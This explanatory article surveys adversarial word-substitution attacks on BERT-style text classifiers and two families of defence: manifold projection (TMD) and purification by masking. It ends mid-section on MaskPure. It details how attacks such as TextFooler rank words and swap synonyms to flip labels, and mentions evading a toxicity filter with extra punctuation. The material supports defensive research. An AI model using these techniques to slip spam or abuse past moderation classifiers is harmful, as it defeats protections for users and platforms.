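# Manifold-projection and contrastive defences for text models

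## Adversarial text, embeddings and the data manifold

Manifold-projection and contrastive defences are two families of methods for protecting text models against adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model errs, while a person would still give the original label. With images the alteration is usually a faint pattern of noise. With text it is a change of wording, and the change can look quite innocent. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, took a news item about South Korean scientists enriching uranium and replaced "nuclear" with "atomic". The classifier moved the item from science and technology to world news, and its confidence rose from 74% to 87%. (A reader could defend either label, but hardly a change of label on account of that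 one word.)

Text classifiers filter spam and abuse, so spammers have a practical reason to look for wording that gets through. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) recounts that extra full stops and spaces lowered the toxicity scores from Perspective, a Google service for flagging abusive comments. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) notes that researchers have since extended synonym attacks from classifiers to models that rank search results, and argues that these ranking models have flaws similar to those of the reward models that score a language model's answers.

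### From sentence to label

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) uses this line from a film review as a target: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." A classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative first splits the line into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a table and adds another vector that encodes the token's position in the line.

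These vectors then pass through the encoder, a stack of layers. The base version of BERT, the 2018 Google model that most of this research uses, has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each vector. Each layer adds a correction to every token's vector based on the other tokens, so after a few layers the vector for "contrived" also carries information about the situations and the characters. The vectors inside the model, one per token, are called its hidden states.

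The final step uses one vector for the whole text. BERT's input begins with a special marker, and the marker's hidden state after the last layer serves as the text's embedding. Other models take the embedding from elsewhere, such as the last token in XLNet. The encoder F maps the text x to its embedding t = F(x), a point in 768-dimensional space. A small classifier C then computes a score for each label from t, and the label with the highest score is the prediction, here "negative".

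So C's output depends only on t. An attacker who edits the words succeeds only if the edit moves t across the boundary between two labels, and a defender can act on t without changing the words.

### How a word-substitution attack works

TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues, is the most common example of a word-substitution attack. It swaps some words in a text for near-synonyms until the model's prediction changes. In one film review, it changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the prediction flipped to positive. The model attacked was an LSTM, an older kind of network than BERT, but the attack proceeds in the same way on both. Given a text x, the attacker wants a text x′ that the model labels differently from x, while a similarity score Sim(x, x′) stays above some threshold ε.

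A 44-word news item with 50 possible substitutes for each word has 51⁴⁴ variants, about 10⁷⁵. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) stresses that this number grows exponentially with length. Attackers cannot try every variant, so they search greedily, one word at a time.

TextFooler begins by finding out which words matter. It deletes each word w in turn and records how far the model's score for the correct label y falls:

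I(w) = score of y for the full text − score of y for the text without w.

If deleting a word changes the label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's score to that word's importance. It then drops function words such as "the" and works through the remaining words, starting with the most important. For each word, it collects candidate replacements, discards those that are the wrong part of speech or change the sentence's meaning too much, and tries the rest on the model. If any flip the label, TextFooler picks the one of those that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next word.

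Much of the attack's success depends on the ranking. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same proportion of words in news items but chose the words at random, BERT still classified 80.8% of the items correctly, compared with 12.5% when they used the ranking. Anything that spoils the ranking will therefore make a model look much stronger against this kind of attack, whether or not it improves the model's classifications.

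Three attacks recur throughout the literature, and they differ mostly in where they get substitute words. PWWS (Ren and colleagues) takes synonyms from the dictionary WordNet and swaps names for other names of the same type. It orders the replacements by each word's importance multiplied by the drop in score that its best substitute causes. TextFooler takes a word's 50 nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses a second copy of BERT to predict which words would fit at that place in the sentence. It leaves the original word visible, because a model filling the gap in "I like the …" will predict "dog" as readily as "cat".

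An attack can also fail because a person would no longer give the altered text its original label. Human judges gave the original and altered text the same label 92% of the time for TextFooler's film reviews and 85% of the time for a set of short inference problems. Some substitutions are plainly bad, such as replacing "shows" with "testify" in a sentence about a man who shows the ransom money to another. An error on such a sentence shouldn't necessarily count against the model.

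All three attacks are black-box attacks, meaning the attacker sees only the model's outputs. In this literature, those outputs normally include confidence scores as well as the label, and the ranking step depends on the scores. A white-box attack also uses the model's parameters and gradients. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the input vectors would raise the model's error fastest, so the attacker doesn't have to search for it by querying the model. *WADBERT* (2026), which describes a BERT-based detector of attacks on websites, reports accuracies between 63% and 84% under four black-box attacks, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack, but only limited robustness against a gradient-based attack.

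Attackers can also misspell words or insert whole sentences. Word substitution became the standard test because, as Dong and colleagues argue, spelling and grammar checkers catch many of the cruder edits but not a well-chosen synonym.

### The common test conditions

Early papers on defences were hard to compare because each set its own rules for how many words an attacker could change, where the synonyms came from and how often the attacker could query the model. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested eleven defences under one set of rules, which many later papers adopted. The rules cover two datasets, AG News, which contains short news items in four categories, and IMDB, which contains long film reviews.

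| Limit on the attacker | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of words changed | at most 30% on AG News, 10% on IMDB |
| Candidates per word | at most 50 |
| Similarity to the original text | at least 0.84 |
| Queries to the model | at most 50 × the number of words |

An attack may change a smaller share of the words on IMDB because the reviews are longer. An average AG News item has 44 words, which allows 13 changes and 2,200 queries, while an average IMDB review has 208 words, which allows 20 changes and 10,400 queries. Candidates are limited to 50 because adding more hardly lowered the attacked model's accuracy any further. In *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Nguyen and Luu (2022) added customer reviews from Yelp and limited changes to 10% of the words there too.

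The figure of 0.84 traces back to TextFooler and was not derived from a study of what readers accept as the same meaning. According to a comment in the source code of TextAttack, the open-source library that most of these papers use to run attacks, TextFooler's released code left out a division by π when it computed the angle between two sentence vectors. TextAttack corrects this error and gets 1 − 0.5/π, or 0.8408, which corresponds to an angle of about 29 degrees between the vectors of the old and new wording, measured over a window of 15 words.

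Another rule is that the defender may not use the attacker's list of synonyms. SAFER, a defence that classifies many randomly reworded copies of a text and combines the results, kept 46.6% accuracy against TextFooler on AG News when it used the attacker's list and 31.8% when it did not.

Most of the results use two measures. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test texts. Accuracy under attack is the share of test texts that the model still classifies correctly after a given attack has tried to change the prediction. If a model classifies 940 of 1,000 test texts correctly, its clean accuracy is 94%. The attacker skips the 60 texts the model already gets wrong and flips the prediction on 750 of the other 940. That leaves 190 correct, so accuracy under attack is 19%. Li and colleagues report similar figures for BERT without any defence on AG News, with 94.5% clean accuracy and 19.1% accuracy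 under the TextFooler attack. Because attacks are slow, papers usually compute accuracy under attack on a random sample of 1,000 texts and clean accuracy on the full test set.

Both figures need some care. Accuracy under attack depends on the attacker as much as on the model, because a text counts as safe if the search used finds no successful perturbation within its budget. A better search might find one. Only a certificate, a proof that no perturbation within a stated set changes the prediction, rules that out. The baselines also vary between papers. For undefended BERT on AG News under TextFooler, Nguyen and Luu report 27.9%, and Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *DiffuseDef*, report 10.2%. Both groups say they follow the 2021 rules, and their clean accuracies are within a fraction of a point of the benchmark's. Differences in training or in the sample may explain the gap, but whatever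 the cause, equal gains reported in different papers are not comparable.

### Embedding space and the manifold hypothesis

Methods from image research do not carry over directly to text, mainly because text is discrete. Gradients describe the effect of tiny continuous changes, such as brightening a pixel by one per cent, but no word lies one per cent of the way from "contrived" to "engineered". If an attacker moves a word's vector slightly along the gradient, the result will almost never be the vector of an actual word. Defenders have an easier time because they can work on the encoder's output, which is a point in a continuous space. They can shift that point without turning it back into words, since the classifier takes only the vector.

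The defender needs some idea of where the point ought to be, and the manifold hypothesis offers one. It holds that natural data lie on or near a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, like a curved sheet of paper hanging in a large hall. Two numbers are enough to give a position on the sheet, and almost every point in the hall lies off it. For text, the surrounding space is the embedding space, with its 768 dimensions, and the surface, called the data manifold, is where the embeddings of natural texts are assumed to lie. Moving along the manifold leads to the embedding of another natural text, but moving off it leads to a region where the classifier had no training examples and its boundary between labels could run almost anywhere. The off-manifold conjecture claims that adversarial examples tend to be moves off the manifold.

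A single manifold is probably too simple a model for language. Nguyen and Luu assume several separate manifolds because earlier studies found that embeddings from language models fall into disjoint clusters. Whether there is one manifold or several, there is some evidence that they are low-dimensional. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, measured the hidden states of six language models and found that they occupy only 1 to 3% of the available dimensions, which would be about 8 to 23 dimensions in a 768-dimensional space.

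The main evidence against the manifold hypothesis concerns the model's token embedding table, which assigns a vector to each token. On a smooth surface of k dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance r of a point grows like rᵏ, so a log-log plot of that number against r is a straight line with slope k. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, found significant changes of slope around tokens in all four language models they tested. Mabrok replies that the table is only a starting point, which later layers organise into something smoother. However, Robinson and colleagues prove that under certain conditions irregularities in the table persist into the output of a typical transformer, the type of network BERT is. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) makes a weaker assumption, that a smooth surface approximates the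 data within each small neighbourhood of meaning.

This does not settle the question for the defences, which use one embedding per text rather than the table of token embeddings. They can also work without a smooth manifold if natural texts fill a small part of the space, a model can learn roughly where that part is, and successful attacks tend to fall outside it.

### Two responses and a dispute

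Projection defences leave the encoder unchanged and act at test time. They replace the embedding of an incoming text with a nearby point on a learned approximation of the manifold, and the classifier then labels that point. Nguyen and Luu's Textual Manifold-based Defense is the leading example for text. Contrastive defences act during training, using a loss that trains the model to give a text and its altered copies nearly the same representation and to keep other texts at a distance, so that swapping a synonym has little effect on the embedding.

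Both approaches have raised accuracy under attack, but researchers disagree about why. Supporters hold that the model now handles altered texts correctly. Sceptics suspect that in many cases the adversarial examples still exist and the usual attacks have merely lost the signal that guided them. If so, an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, would find them again. The 2021 benchmark gives some reason for this suspicion. When Li and colleagues had SAFER take a majority vote over its reworded copies instead of averaging their scores, its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.8% to 78.6%, which they attributed to the vote depriving the attacker of usable scores.

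## The case for projecting text embeddings onto a learned manifold

Projecting a text's embedding onto a learned manifold aims to undo an attack without knowing which words changed. If the classifier receives roughly the embedding that the original text would have had, it handles the altered text correctly.

If a successful substitution moves the embedding t only a short way off the manifold, the nearest natural point should be close to the original text's embedding, and the classifier should give it the original label. An attacker could still look for a substitution that moves the embedding from one natural point to another with a different label. But Nguyen and Luu, who built Textual Manifold-based Defense (TMD) on this argument, cite research on images in which such cases count as ordinary generalisation errors, the kind a classifier also makes on unaltered inputs. If that is right, an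 attacker facing a perfect projection could exploit only these generalisation errors.

### How Defense-GAN projects an image

The method comes from image research. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) trains a generative adversarial network (GAN) on clean images. A GAN consists of a generator G, which turns a short vector of random numbers z into an image, and a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. Training the two against each other makes the generated images more like real ones. Given a possibly altered image x, Defense-GAN searches for the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖². It starts from R random vectors, takes L steps of gradient descent from each, and passes the best G(z) to the classifier in place of x. Because the generator was trained only on clean images, G(z) should reproduce the object and leave out the adversarial noise.

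With L = 200 and R = 10, the accuracy of one classifier of handwritten digits under a black-box attack rose from 21% to 88%. On pictures of clothing, the same set-up raised accuracy only from 31% to 37%. Both results predate stronger attacks on the method. Samangouei and colleagues also noticed that too many gradient steps lowered accuracy under attack because the search began to reproduce some of the noise, a trade-off that also occurs with text.

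### Why an ordinary GAN does not fit text embeddings

TMD applies the plan to the embedding t instead of the text. Nguyen and Luu fine-tune an encoder for the task in the usual way, compute the embedding of every training text, and then train a generator on those embeddings. Training the generator requires no attacked texts or synonym lists, so TMD doesn't depend on guessing where the attacker gets substitute words. A defender can also add TMD to an existing model.

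But an ordinary GAN cannot match the separate clusters of embeddings that Nguyen and Luu assume. Its generator is a continuous function, so a small change in the input z makes a small change in the output. The generator draws z from a normal distribution, which can produce any d-dimensional vector, and the space of these vectors is connected, meaning that it is all one piece. A continuous function maps a connected space to a connected image, so all the embeddings that the generator can produce must also form one piece.

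A one-dimensional example shows the problem. Suppose real data lie near −1 and near +1, with nothing in between. If a continuous generator produces −1 for one value of z and +1 for another, it also produces every number between them. The generator can avoid this only by leaving out one of the clusters. Either outcome is bad for a defence. If a cluster is missing, its embeddings have no natural point to return to. If the generator fills the gap, an embedding that an attacker has pushed there is already close to a point that the defence treats as natural, so the projection barely moves it.

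The theorem guarantees a bridge between clusters but sets no lower limit on how often the generator produces points on it, so it doesn't settle how much the bridge matters in practice. A very steep generator could cross the gap so quickly that few random vectors end up there. The experiment by Nguyen and Luu described below tests whether real generators do this.

### The training objective

Nguyen and Luu's solution is InfoGAN, an existing type of GAN whose generator takes both a vector z and a code c that has one of K values. The generator is continuous in z, but c is discrete, so the outputs can form up to K separate pieces. They used between 50 and 200 codes, and vectors z of 20 to 40 numbers, to generate embeddings of 768 numbers.

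The training objective has three terms. The first is the standard GAN contest, in which the discriminator D outputs its estimate of the probability that an embedding is real:

V(D, G) = average of log D(t) over real embeddings + average of log(1 − D(G(z, c))) over generated ones.

D is trained to raise V and G to lower it. If G's embeddings became indistinguishable from real ones, D's best output would be 1/2 for every embedding.

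That term alone gives the generator no reason to use the code. It could ignore c and go back to producing one connected piece. The second term prevents this by rewarding mutual information between the code and the output, which is the amount by which seeing the output reduces one's uncertainty about the code:

I(c; G(z, c)) = H(c) − H(c | G(z, c)).

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With 50 equally likely codes, H(c) is log 50, or about 3.9. The mutual information ranges from 0, when the generator's output doesn't depend on the code, to about 3.9, when each code has its own region and can be identified from the output.

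Computing this quantity exactly would require the true probability of each code given an embedding, P(c | t), which nobody has. InfoGAN therefore trains another network, Q(c | t), to guess the code from the embedding. Putting Q's guesses in place of the true probabilities can only lower the result, because the error this introduces is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is never negative. So

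I(c; G(z, c)) ≥ average of log Q(c | G(z, c)) + H(c),

and raising the average on the right, called L_I, pushes up a floor under the mutual information. With 50 codes, L_I is −3.9 if Q spreads its guesses evenly, and it approaches 0 as Q learns to name the right code with confidence. G and Q both train to raise it, so they cooperate here, while G and D compete.

The third term concerns how often each code comes up. The original InfoGAN draws all codes equally often, but nobody knows the true number of clusters in advance, and some clusters surely hold more texts than others. TMD therefore gives the codes probabilities r = (r₁, …, r_K) and learns them by minimising

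L_P = average over real embeddings of the cross-entropy between Q(c | t) and r.

This is smallest when r equals Q's average answer. If Q assigns 70% of real texts to code 1, 30% to code 2 and none to code 3, then r moves towards (0.7, 0.3, 0), and the generator stops using code 3. A defender can thus start with too many codes and let the surplus die out. Together the terms give the full objective:

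minimise over G, Q and r, and maximise over D: V(D, G) − λL_I(G, Q) + L_P(r).

The constant λ sets the weight of the second term, and the minus sign is there because G and Q should make L_I large.

The learned probabilities, r, are the least important part. Nguyen and Luu tuned the training separately for each encoder and dataset. In four of the nine combinations, including all three with BERT, the best learning rate for r was zero, so r stayed at its starting values. They report that this rate and the number of codes had little effect on robustness, and that the learning rates of G and D mattered most.

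### The projection step by step

After training, TMD processes an incoming text x in five steps.

1. The encoder computes the embedding t = F(x).
2. Q picks the cluster that t most likely belongs to, c = Q(c | t).
3. TMD draws k random vectors z₁, …, z_k.
4. The generator turns each one into a candidate G(z, c), and TMD keeps the candidate closest to t.
5. The classifier labels that candidate instead of t.

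A toy case in two dimensions shows how this can reverse an attack. Suppose that the classifier answers "negative" when the second coordinate is below 0.5 and "positive" when it is above. An attacker has altered a negative review so that its embedding is t = (1.0, 0.8), which the classifier would label positive. Q picks a cluster, and three random draws give these candidates:

| Candidate | Distance to t | Label |
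|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.1) | 1.06 | negative |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.71 | negative |
| (0.4, 0.3) | 0.78 | negative |

TMD selects (0.9, 0.1), and the prediction returns to negative. This point keeps most of t's first coordinate, along which the cluster varies, and discards most of the second, which had moved t away from the cluster.

In this example, the second step determined the result. Every candidate came from a cluster on the negative side, so any of them would have restored the label. If Q had selected a cluster on the positive side, drawing more candidates would not have helped. TMD therefore depends heavily on Q selecting the right cluster for an embedding that an attacker has moved, although Q was trained only on generated and natural embeddings. Nguyen and Luu do not report how often Q selects the right one.

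### The main results

Nguyen and Luu tested TMD on the three datasets with three encoders: BERT, RoBERTa (a version of BERT with improved training) and XLNet. For Yelp they used 63,000 of nearly 600,000 reviews, to save computing time. They ran PWWS, TextFooler and BERT-Attack on 1,000 test texts from each dataset under the 2021 rules, and compared TMD with three other defences: SAFER, ASCC (the method of Dong and colleagues) and DNE. ASCC and DNE train the model on mixtures of the vectors of a word and its synonyms, so that it learns to give the same answer for any such mixture.

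The table gives accuracy under attack in per cent. Each cell lists the results for PWWS, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, in that order, and the middle column shows the best result among the three competing methods for each attack.

| Encoder and dataset | No defence | Best rival | TMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | 39.2 / 27.9 / 39.0 | 39.3 / 35.5 / 52.3 | 70.0 / 50.0 / 55.2 |
| BERT, IMDB | 6.5 / 2.3 / 1.0 | 41.4 / 39.1 / 30.7 | 38.7 / 44.2 / 33.7 |
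| BERT, Yelp | 13.7 / 10.5 / 2.8 | 33.3 / 31.2 / 43.8 | 36.8 / 40.9 / 28.6 |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 44.1 / 34.5 / 44.5 | 58.0 / 46.5 / 54.5 | 68.3 / 54.0 / 56.7 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 4.4 / 1.0 / 0.1 | 52.8 / 47.1 / 40.6 | 60.5 / 66.8 / 51.6 |
| RoBERTa, Yelp | 37.0 / 20.1 / 9.0 | 65.6 / 67.9 / 48.3 | 68.9 / 70.9 / 51.0 |
| XLNet, AG News | 34.4 / 28.0 / 37.9 | 48.8 / 38.4 / 44.1 | 66.9 / 54.2 / 56.5 |
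| XLNet, IMDB | 7.1 / 2.3 / 1.4 | 42.9 / 33.2 / 26.6 | 25.3 / 37.9 / 21.3 |
| XLNet, Yelp | 28.0 / 14.0 / 7.2 | 55.4 / 53.0 / 41.3 | 61.4 / 64.8 / 51.2 |

TMD beats the undefended model in all 27 comparisons, usually by a lot. The most striking result may be RoBERTa on IMDB, where BERT-Attack flipped nearly all of the undefended model's predictions, while TMD kept more than half correct. TMD barely reduced accuracy on unaltered texts. BERT's accuracy on AG News fell from 94.39% to 94.29%, and the largest drop across the nine combinations of model and dataset was 0.23 points. ASCC lowered BERT's accuracy by 2.8 points on AG News and 3.7 on IMDB.

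TMD comes first against its rivals in 23 of the 27 comparisons. Seven of those wins are by less than four points, and a gap that small can easily arise by chance when each defence has faced only 1,000 texts. Two of the four losses are large. On Yelp with BERT under BERT-Attack, DNE kept 43.8% and TMD 28.6%, and on IMDB with XLNet under PWWS, DNE kept 42.9% and TMD 25.3%. The other two are SAFER's narrow win on IMDB with BERT under PWWS and DNE's five-point lead on IMDB with XLNet under BERT-Attack.

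All four losses are on the two datasets with longer texts. Nguyen and Luu attribute the generally lower figures there to the extra room a long text gives the attacker. That can't fully explain the losses, because TMD won every comparison on the same datasets with RoBERTa. Another possible cause is the quality of the manifold learned for a particular encoder.

TMD had mixed results on larger encoders. On IMDB, it raised large BERT's accuracy under BERT-Attack from 16.5% to 44.1%, and large RoBERTa's from 4.1% to 61.6%. But on AG News, large BERT improved only from 26.2% to 30.0% under the same attack and lost 1.8 points of clean accuracy. These encoders produce embeddings of 1,024 numbers, so Nguyen and Luu had to build a larger generator. They present the results as a success overall, which is fair for IMDB but generous for large BERT on AG News.

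### What the ablations isolate

An ablation replaces or removes one part of a method to see what that part contributes. In their most important ablation, Nguyen and Luu tested the connectedness argument by replacing InfoGAN with DCGAN, a GAN with the same network design but no code, so that its outputs form a single piece. The figures are for IMDB under BERT-Attack.

| Encoder | Reconstruction error, InfoGAN | Reconstruction error, DCGAN | Accuracy under attack, InfoGAN | Accuracy under attack, DCGAN |
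|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3.12 | 3.71 | 33.7 | 4.3 |
| RoBERTa | 17.68 | 19.64 | 51.6 | 2.9 |
| XLNet | 4.68 | 7.06 | 19.2 | 4.0 |

(The main results give 21.3 for XLNet instead of 19.2.) With a connected generator, nearly all the protection disappears. This is the best evidence in the paper that the shape of the learned manifold matters. DCGAN reconstructs RoBERTa's embeddings only 11% less accurately than InfoGAN does, and clean accuracy hardly changes, yet accuracy under attack falls from 51.6% to 2.9%. A slightly worse overall fit is unlikely to explain so large a drop. Both results would make sense if DCGAN fits natural texts tolerably but also generates points between the clusters, onto which adversarial embeddings can be projected. The DCGAN version also draws its candidates at random, so random draws alone cannot account for TMD's gains, though they may also disrupt an attacker's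 search.

However, the swap changes two things at once. DCGAN has no codes, so it has no Q to pick a cluster, and its k candidates come from the whole range of natural texts instead of the neighbourhood of t. Some of the collapse may come from losing Q. Keeping InfoGAN but choosing among all its clusters by distance alone could separate the two effects.

The other two ablations concern the search for the nearest point, and both suggest that a more thorough search does not improve the defence. Nguyen and Luu varied k, the number of random draws, and found that accuracy under attack peaked at a moderate value and then declined slightly. They also tried a search like Defense-GAN's, which refines each random draw with ten steps of gradient descent. With BERT on IMDB under BERT-Attack, this search gave an accuracy of 26.5% to 33.1%, depending on the step size, compared with 33.7% for plain sampling.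 The best of these results is too close to plain sampling to call a difference, and the extra steps take more time.

Their explanation is that a long search ends up with values of z that were rare in the generator's training. The resulting embedding is closer to t but may no longer lie on the true manifold. Samangouei and colleagues' observation about images suggests a simpler account, in which a closer match to an altered input also copies more of the alteration. The two accounts are compatible. On both, the point on the learned manifold nearest to t is not quite the embedding of the original text, which is what the defender wants. A rough search may come nearer to that embedding because it can't match t very closely.

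Nguyen and Luu also measured how far texts lie from the learned manifold and found that attacked texts were farther from it than natural ones, as the argument for projection requires. The limitation they stress most is speed. TMD took 56 seconds to classify 1,000 film reviews, compared with 27 seconds for undefended BERT. They leave open whether projection would work better on the hidden states of earlier layers, on an average of the token vectors, or with a more advanced generative model.

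### An independent re-test

In *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) retested TMD as a baseline for their own defence, AdvFooler, which adds random noise to the hidden states. They followed the same 2021 rules and also attacked 1,000 texts per dataset, so their figures can be compared with the original ones.

| Encoder, dataset and attack | No defence, 2022 | No defence, re-test | TMD, 2022 | TMD, re-test |
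|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News, TextFooler | 27.9 | 36.8 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| BERT, AG News, BERT-Attack | 39.0 | 46.5 | 55.2 | 52.6 |
| BERT, IMDB, TextFooler | 2.3 | 11.9 | 44.2 | 45.1 |
| BERT, IMDB, BERT-Attack | 1.0 | 8.9 | 33.7 | 36.2 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB, TextFooler | 1.0 | 11.4 | 66.8 | 66.4 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB, BERT-Attack | 0.1 | 8.2 | 51.6 | 56.0 |

TMD's own figures hold up very well, but the undefended models did better this time, so its gain on AG News with BERT under BERT-Attack shrinks from 16 points to 6. Rival defences also did better. On IMDB with BERT under TextFooler, SAFER kept 50.5%, up from the 39.1% Nguyen and Luu had measured and ahead of TMD's 45.1%.

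Hoang and colleagues also included defences that the original comparison lacked. On AG News with BERT, FreeLB, which trains the model on small worst-case shifts of its word vectors, came within two points of TMD under both attacks. RanMASK, which hides random words and combines the predictions, scored higher than TMD under both, at 54.6% and 61.1%, but its clean accuracy was only 90.1%, against TMD's 94.4%. With RoBERTa on IMDB, TMD was again the best of the defences tested. TMD added only a third to the running time, while SAFER and RanMASK took more than twenty times as long as the undefended model. The re-test therefore supports the claim that TMD raises accuracy under these attacks with little extra running time, but not that it consistently beats other defences by a large margin.

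### What later researchers took from TMD

Some later researchers used the manifold to detect attacks without projecting embeddings onto it. *Defense-GAN* had already proposed using the reconstruction error this way, since an altered image should lie farther from anything the generator can produce. Two papers on detecting attacked texts, *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) and *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025), cite TMD and similarly argue that a detector only has to tell points on the manifold from points off it. Detection is easier than projection because it doesn't require finding where the embedding came from, but it leaves the text without a label.

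*GenFighter* (Islam, Serra and Jajodia, 2024) also assumes that successful attacks leave the distribution of the training texts. It fits a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to the training embeddings and uses it to score how typical each new text is. If the score is too low, a second model paraphrases the text, then paraphrases the most typical results again, until they score high enough or reach a limit on the number of rounds. The classifier then combines its answers on the best candidates. TMD changes the embedding itself, but GenFighter changes the words, so every embedding its classifier receives belongs to an actual text.

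Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024) pose a more direct challenge in *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*. They estimated how many dimensions the data really occupy at each layer and found that the number falls with depth in BERT and RoBERTa. Perturbations at the last layer are therefore the most likely to leave the manifold, which fits TMD's use of that layer. But while TMD repairs embeddings at test time, their method, SMAAT, freezes the encoder and trains the final classifier on embeddings pushed in the worst direction. For BERT on AG News, SMAAT kept 73.5% under PWWS, 72.2% under TextFooler and 74.7% under BERT-Attack. On Yelp, where TMD had its weakest result against DNE, SMAAT kept 72.8% under BERT-Attack.

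The comparison uses the TMD figures that Nguyen and Luu published, so it is not a second re-test, and SMAAT's undefended BERT was somewhat stronger on IMDB than theirs. These differences are too small to explain the gap. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that TMD suffers from errors in its estimate of the manifold, while SMAAT uses the manifold only to decide which layer to perturb. If that is correct, the premise behind TMD still holds and the weakness lies in its generator.

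*Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents PURE, a defence that uses no model of the manifold. PURE takes a text's hidden states after the last layer, finds the direction in which they are largest overall, and subtracts each state's component in that direction. The encoder is then fine-tuned with this step in place. On short film reviews, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 6.3% to 30.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 90.9%. Wang and colleagues think that more evenly spread embeddings leave fewer weak spots near the boundary between labels. A fixed linear operation can evidently add some robustness without learning where natural texts lie, so a gain in accuracy under attack is not in itself evidence for the manifold explanation. The paper compares PURE with nine other defences on BERT but not with TMD, so it is unclear how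 much a learned manifold adds to what this subtraction achieves.

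## The case for removing the perturbation by masking, rewriting or denoising

TMD needs a generator fitted to each encoder and dataset, and its results depend on the quality of that generator. Another group of researchers thinks defenders can skip fitting a generator, because a model trained on natural text already tends to produce natural text. If a defender masks a word and uses BERT to fill the gap, BERT will usually predict a word that people commonly use there. If the masked word was an odd synonym an attacker had inserted, BERT will probably replace it.

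Purification defences disturb the input with noise or masks at test time, then reconstruct it. The method comes from image research, where a defender adds random noise to a picture and uses a generative model to clean it up. The noise obscures the attacker's pattern, which depends on precise pixel values, and a model trained only on clean pictures is unlikely to restore it. With text, a defender can purify either the words or the hidden states that the encoder computes from them.

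### Masking words and refilling them

BERT suits the job because its original training consisted largely of guessing masked words from their context. Li, Song and Qiu (2022), in *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, make ten copies of the incoming text. In each copy they replace random words with masks and insert some extra masks between words. A masked language model fills all the masks, and the classifier then scores each refilled copy. The final score for a label is the average of its probabilities:

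S(label) = (1/N) × [P(label | copy 1) + … + P(label | copy N)], with N = 10.

One of their examples is a positive IMDB review whose writer worries about oil and keeps running out of space on "powerboards" (power strips). TextFooler flipped undefended BERT's prediction by changing a few words, but it failed against the purified classifier even after changing far more. The table shows two fragments of the review as they go through the process.

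| Stage | Wording | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "oil can not last forever"; "out of space on powerboards" | 93.2% |
| After the attack | "oils can not last endless"; "out of spaces on powerboards" | 80.1% |
| One refilled copy | "oils can not last forever"; "out of them on skateboards" | 81.4% |
| Another refilled copy | "oils can not last endless"; "out of bed on powerboards" | 78.5% |

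The first probability is undefended BERT's, and the second is the purified classifier's average. In the first copy, "endless" has gone back to "forever", as expected from the argument. But the same copy also changes the power strips to skateboards, and in the other copy the writer works out of bed. These changes don't matter for a classifier that only predicts whether the writer liked the film, but they would matter for one that sorted texts by product.

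Most of the attacker's substitutions also survive in each copy, so the method doesn't recover the original text, but it may not need to. A greedy attack stops as soon as the label flips, so the text had the right label one substitution earlier, and undoing a single substitution may be enough to restore it. Suppose an attacker has replaced three words and the defence masks 30% of the words in each copy. All three substitutes are masked in only about 3% of copies (0.3³), but at least one is masked in about 66% (1 − 0.7³). If masking any one of them restores the label, a majority vote over 11 copies will be right about 86% of the time. That assumption is generous, and an attacker who can query the whole defence will keep substituting, as TextFooler did with the review. Still, the calculation shows why the number of copies matters so much.

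Li and colleagues tested this on 100 IMDB reviews, with TextFooler limited to 12 candidates per word. Undefended BERT was 10% accurate under attack. When an ordinary BERT refilled masked words before the text reached an existing classifier, accuracy rose to 20% with one refilled copy and 72% with ten. The full method trains one model both to classify and to fill masks, while adding worst-case shifts to its word vectors. It reached 86%, but a defender can't add it to a classifier without retraining.

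In the main tests, which used 1,000 texts per dataset, the full method raised BERT's accuracy under the same attack from 20.4% to 81.5% on IMDB and from 32.8% to 61.5% on AG News. When the attack could choose from 50 candidates per word, the number the 2021 benchmark allows, accuracy was only 51.0% on IMDB and 34.9% on AG News. Clean accuracy fell by a little over one point on both datasets. Li and colleagues argue that long candidate lists admit poor synonyms that damage the meaning. That criticism is fair, but their best results still come from a weaker attack than the one most later papers use. Their similarity thresholds were also looser than the benchmark's, so none of these figures can be compared with TMD's.

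### Separate models and a different vote

In *MaskPure*, Gietz and Kalita (2024) keep the mask-and-refill procedure but use separate models to fill the masks and classify the text. They suspect that training one model to do both makes the two aims compete. Their mask-filler is a BERT tuned on the dataset's training texts, so that it fills gaps in the style of those texts, such as news items. The classifier is an ordinary fine-tuned BERT with no adversarial training. MaskPure masks 30% of the tokens in each of 11 copies of the input, refills them and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions.

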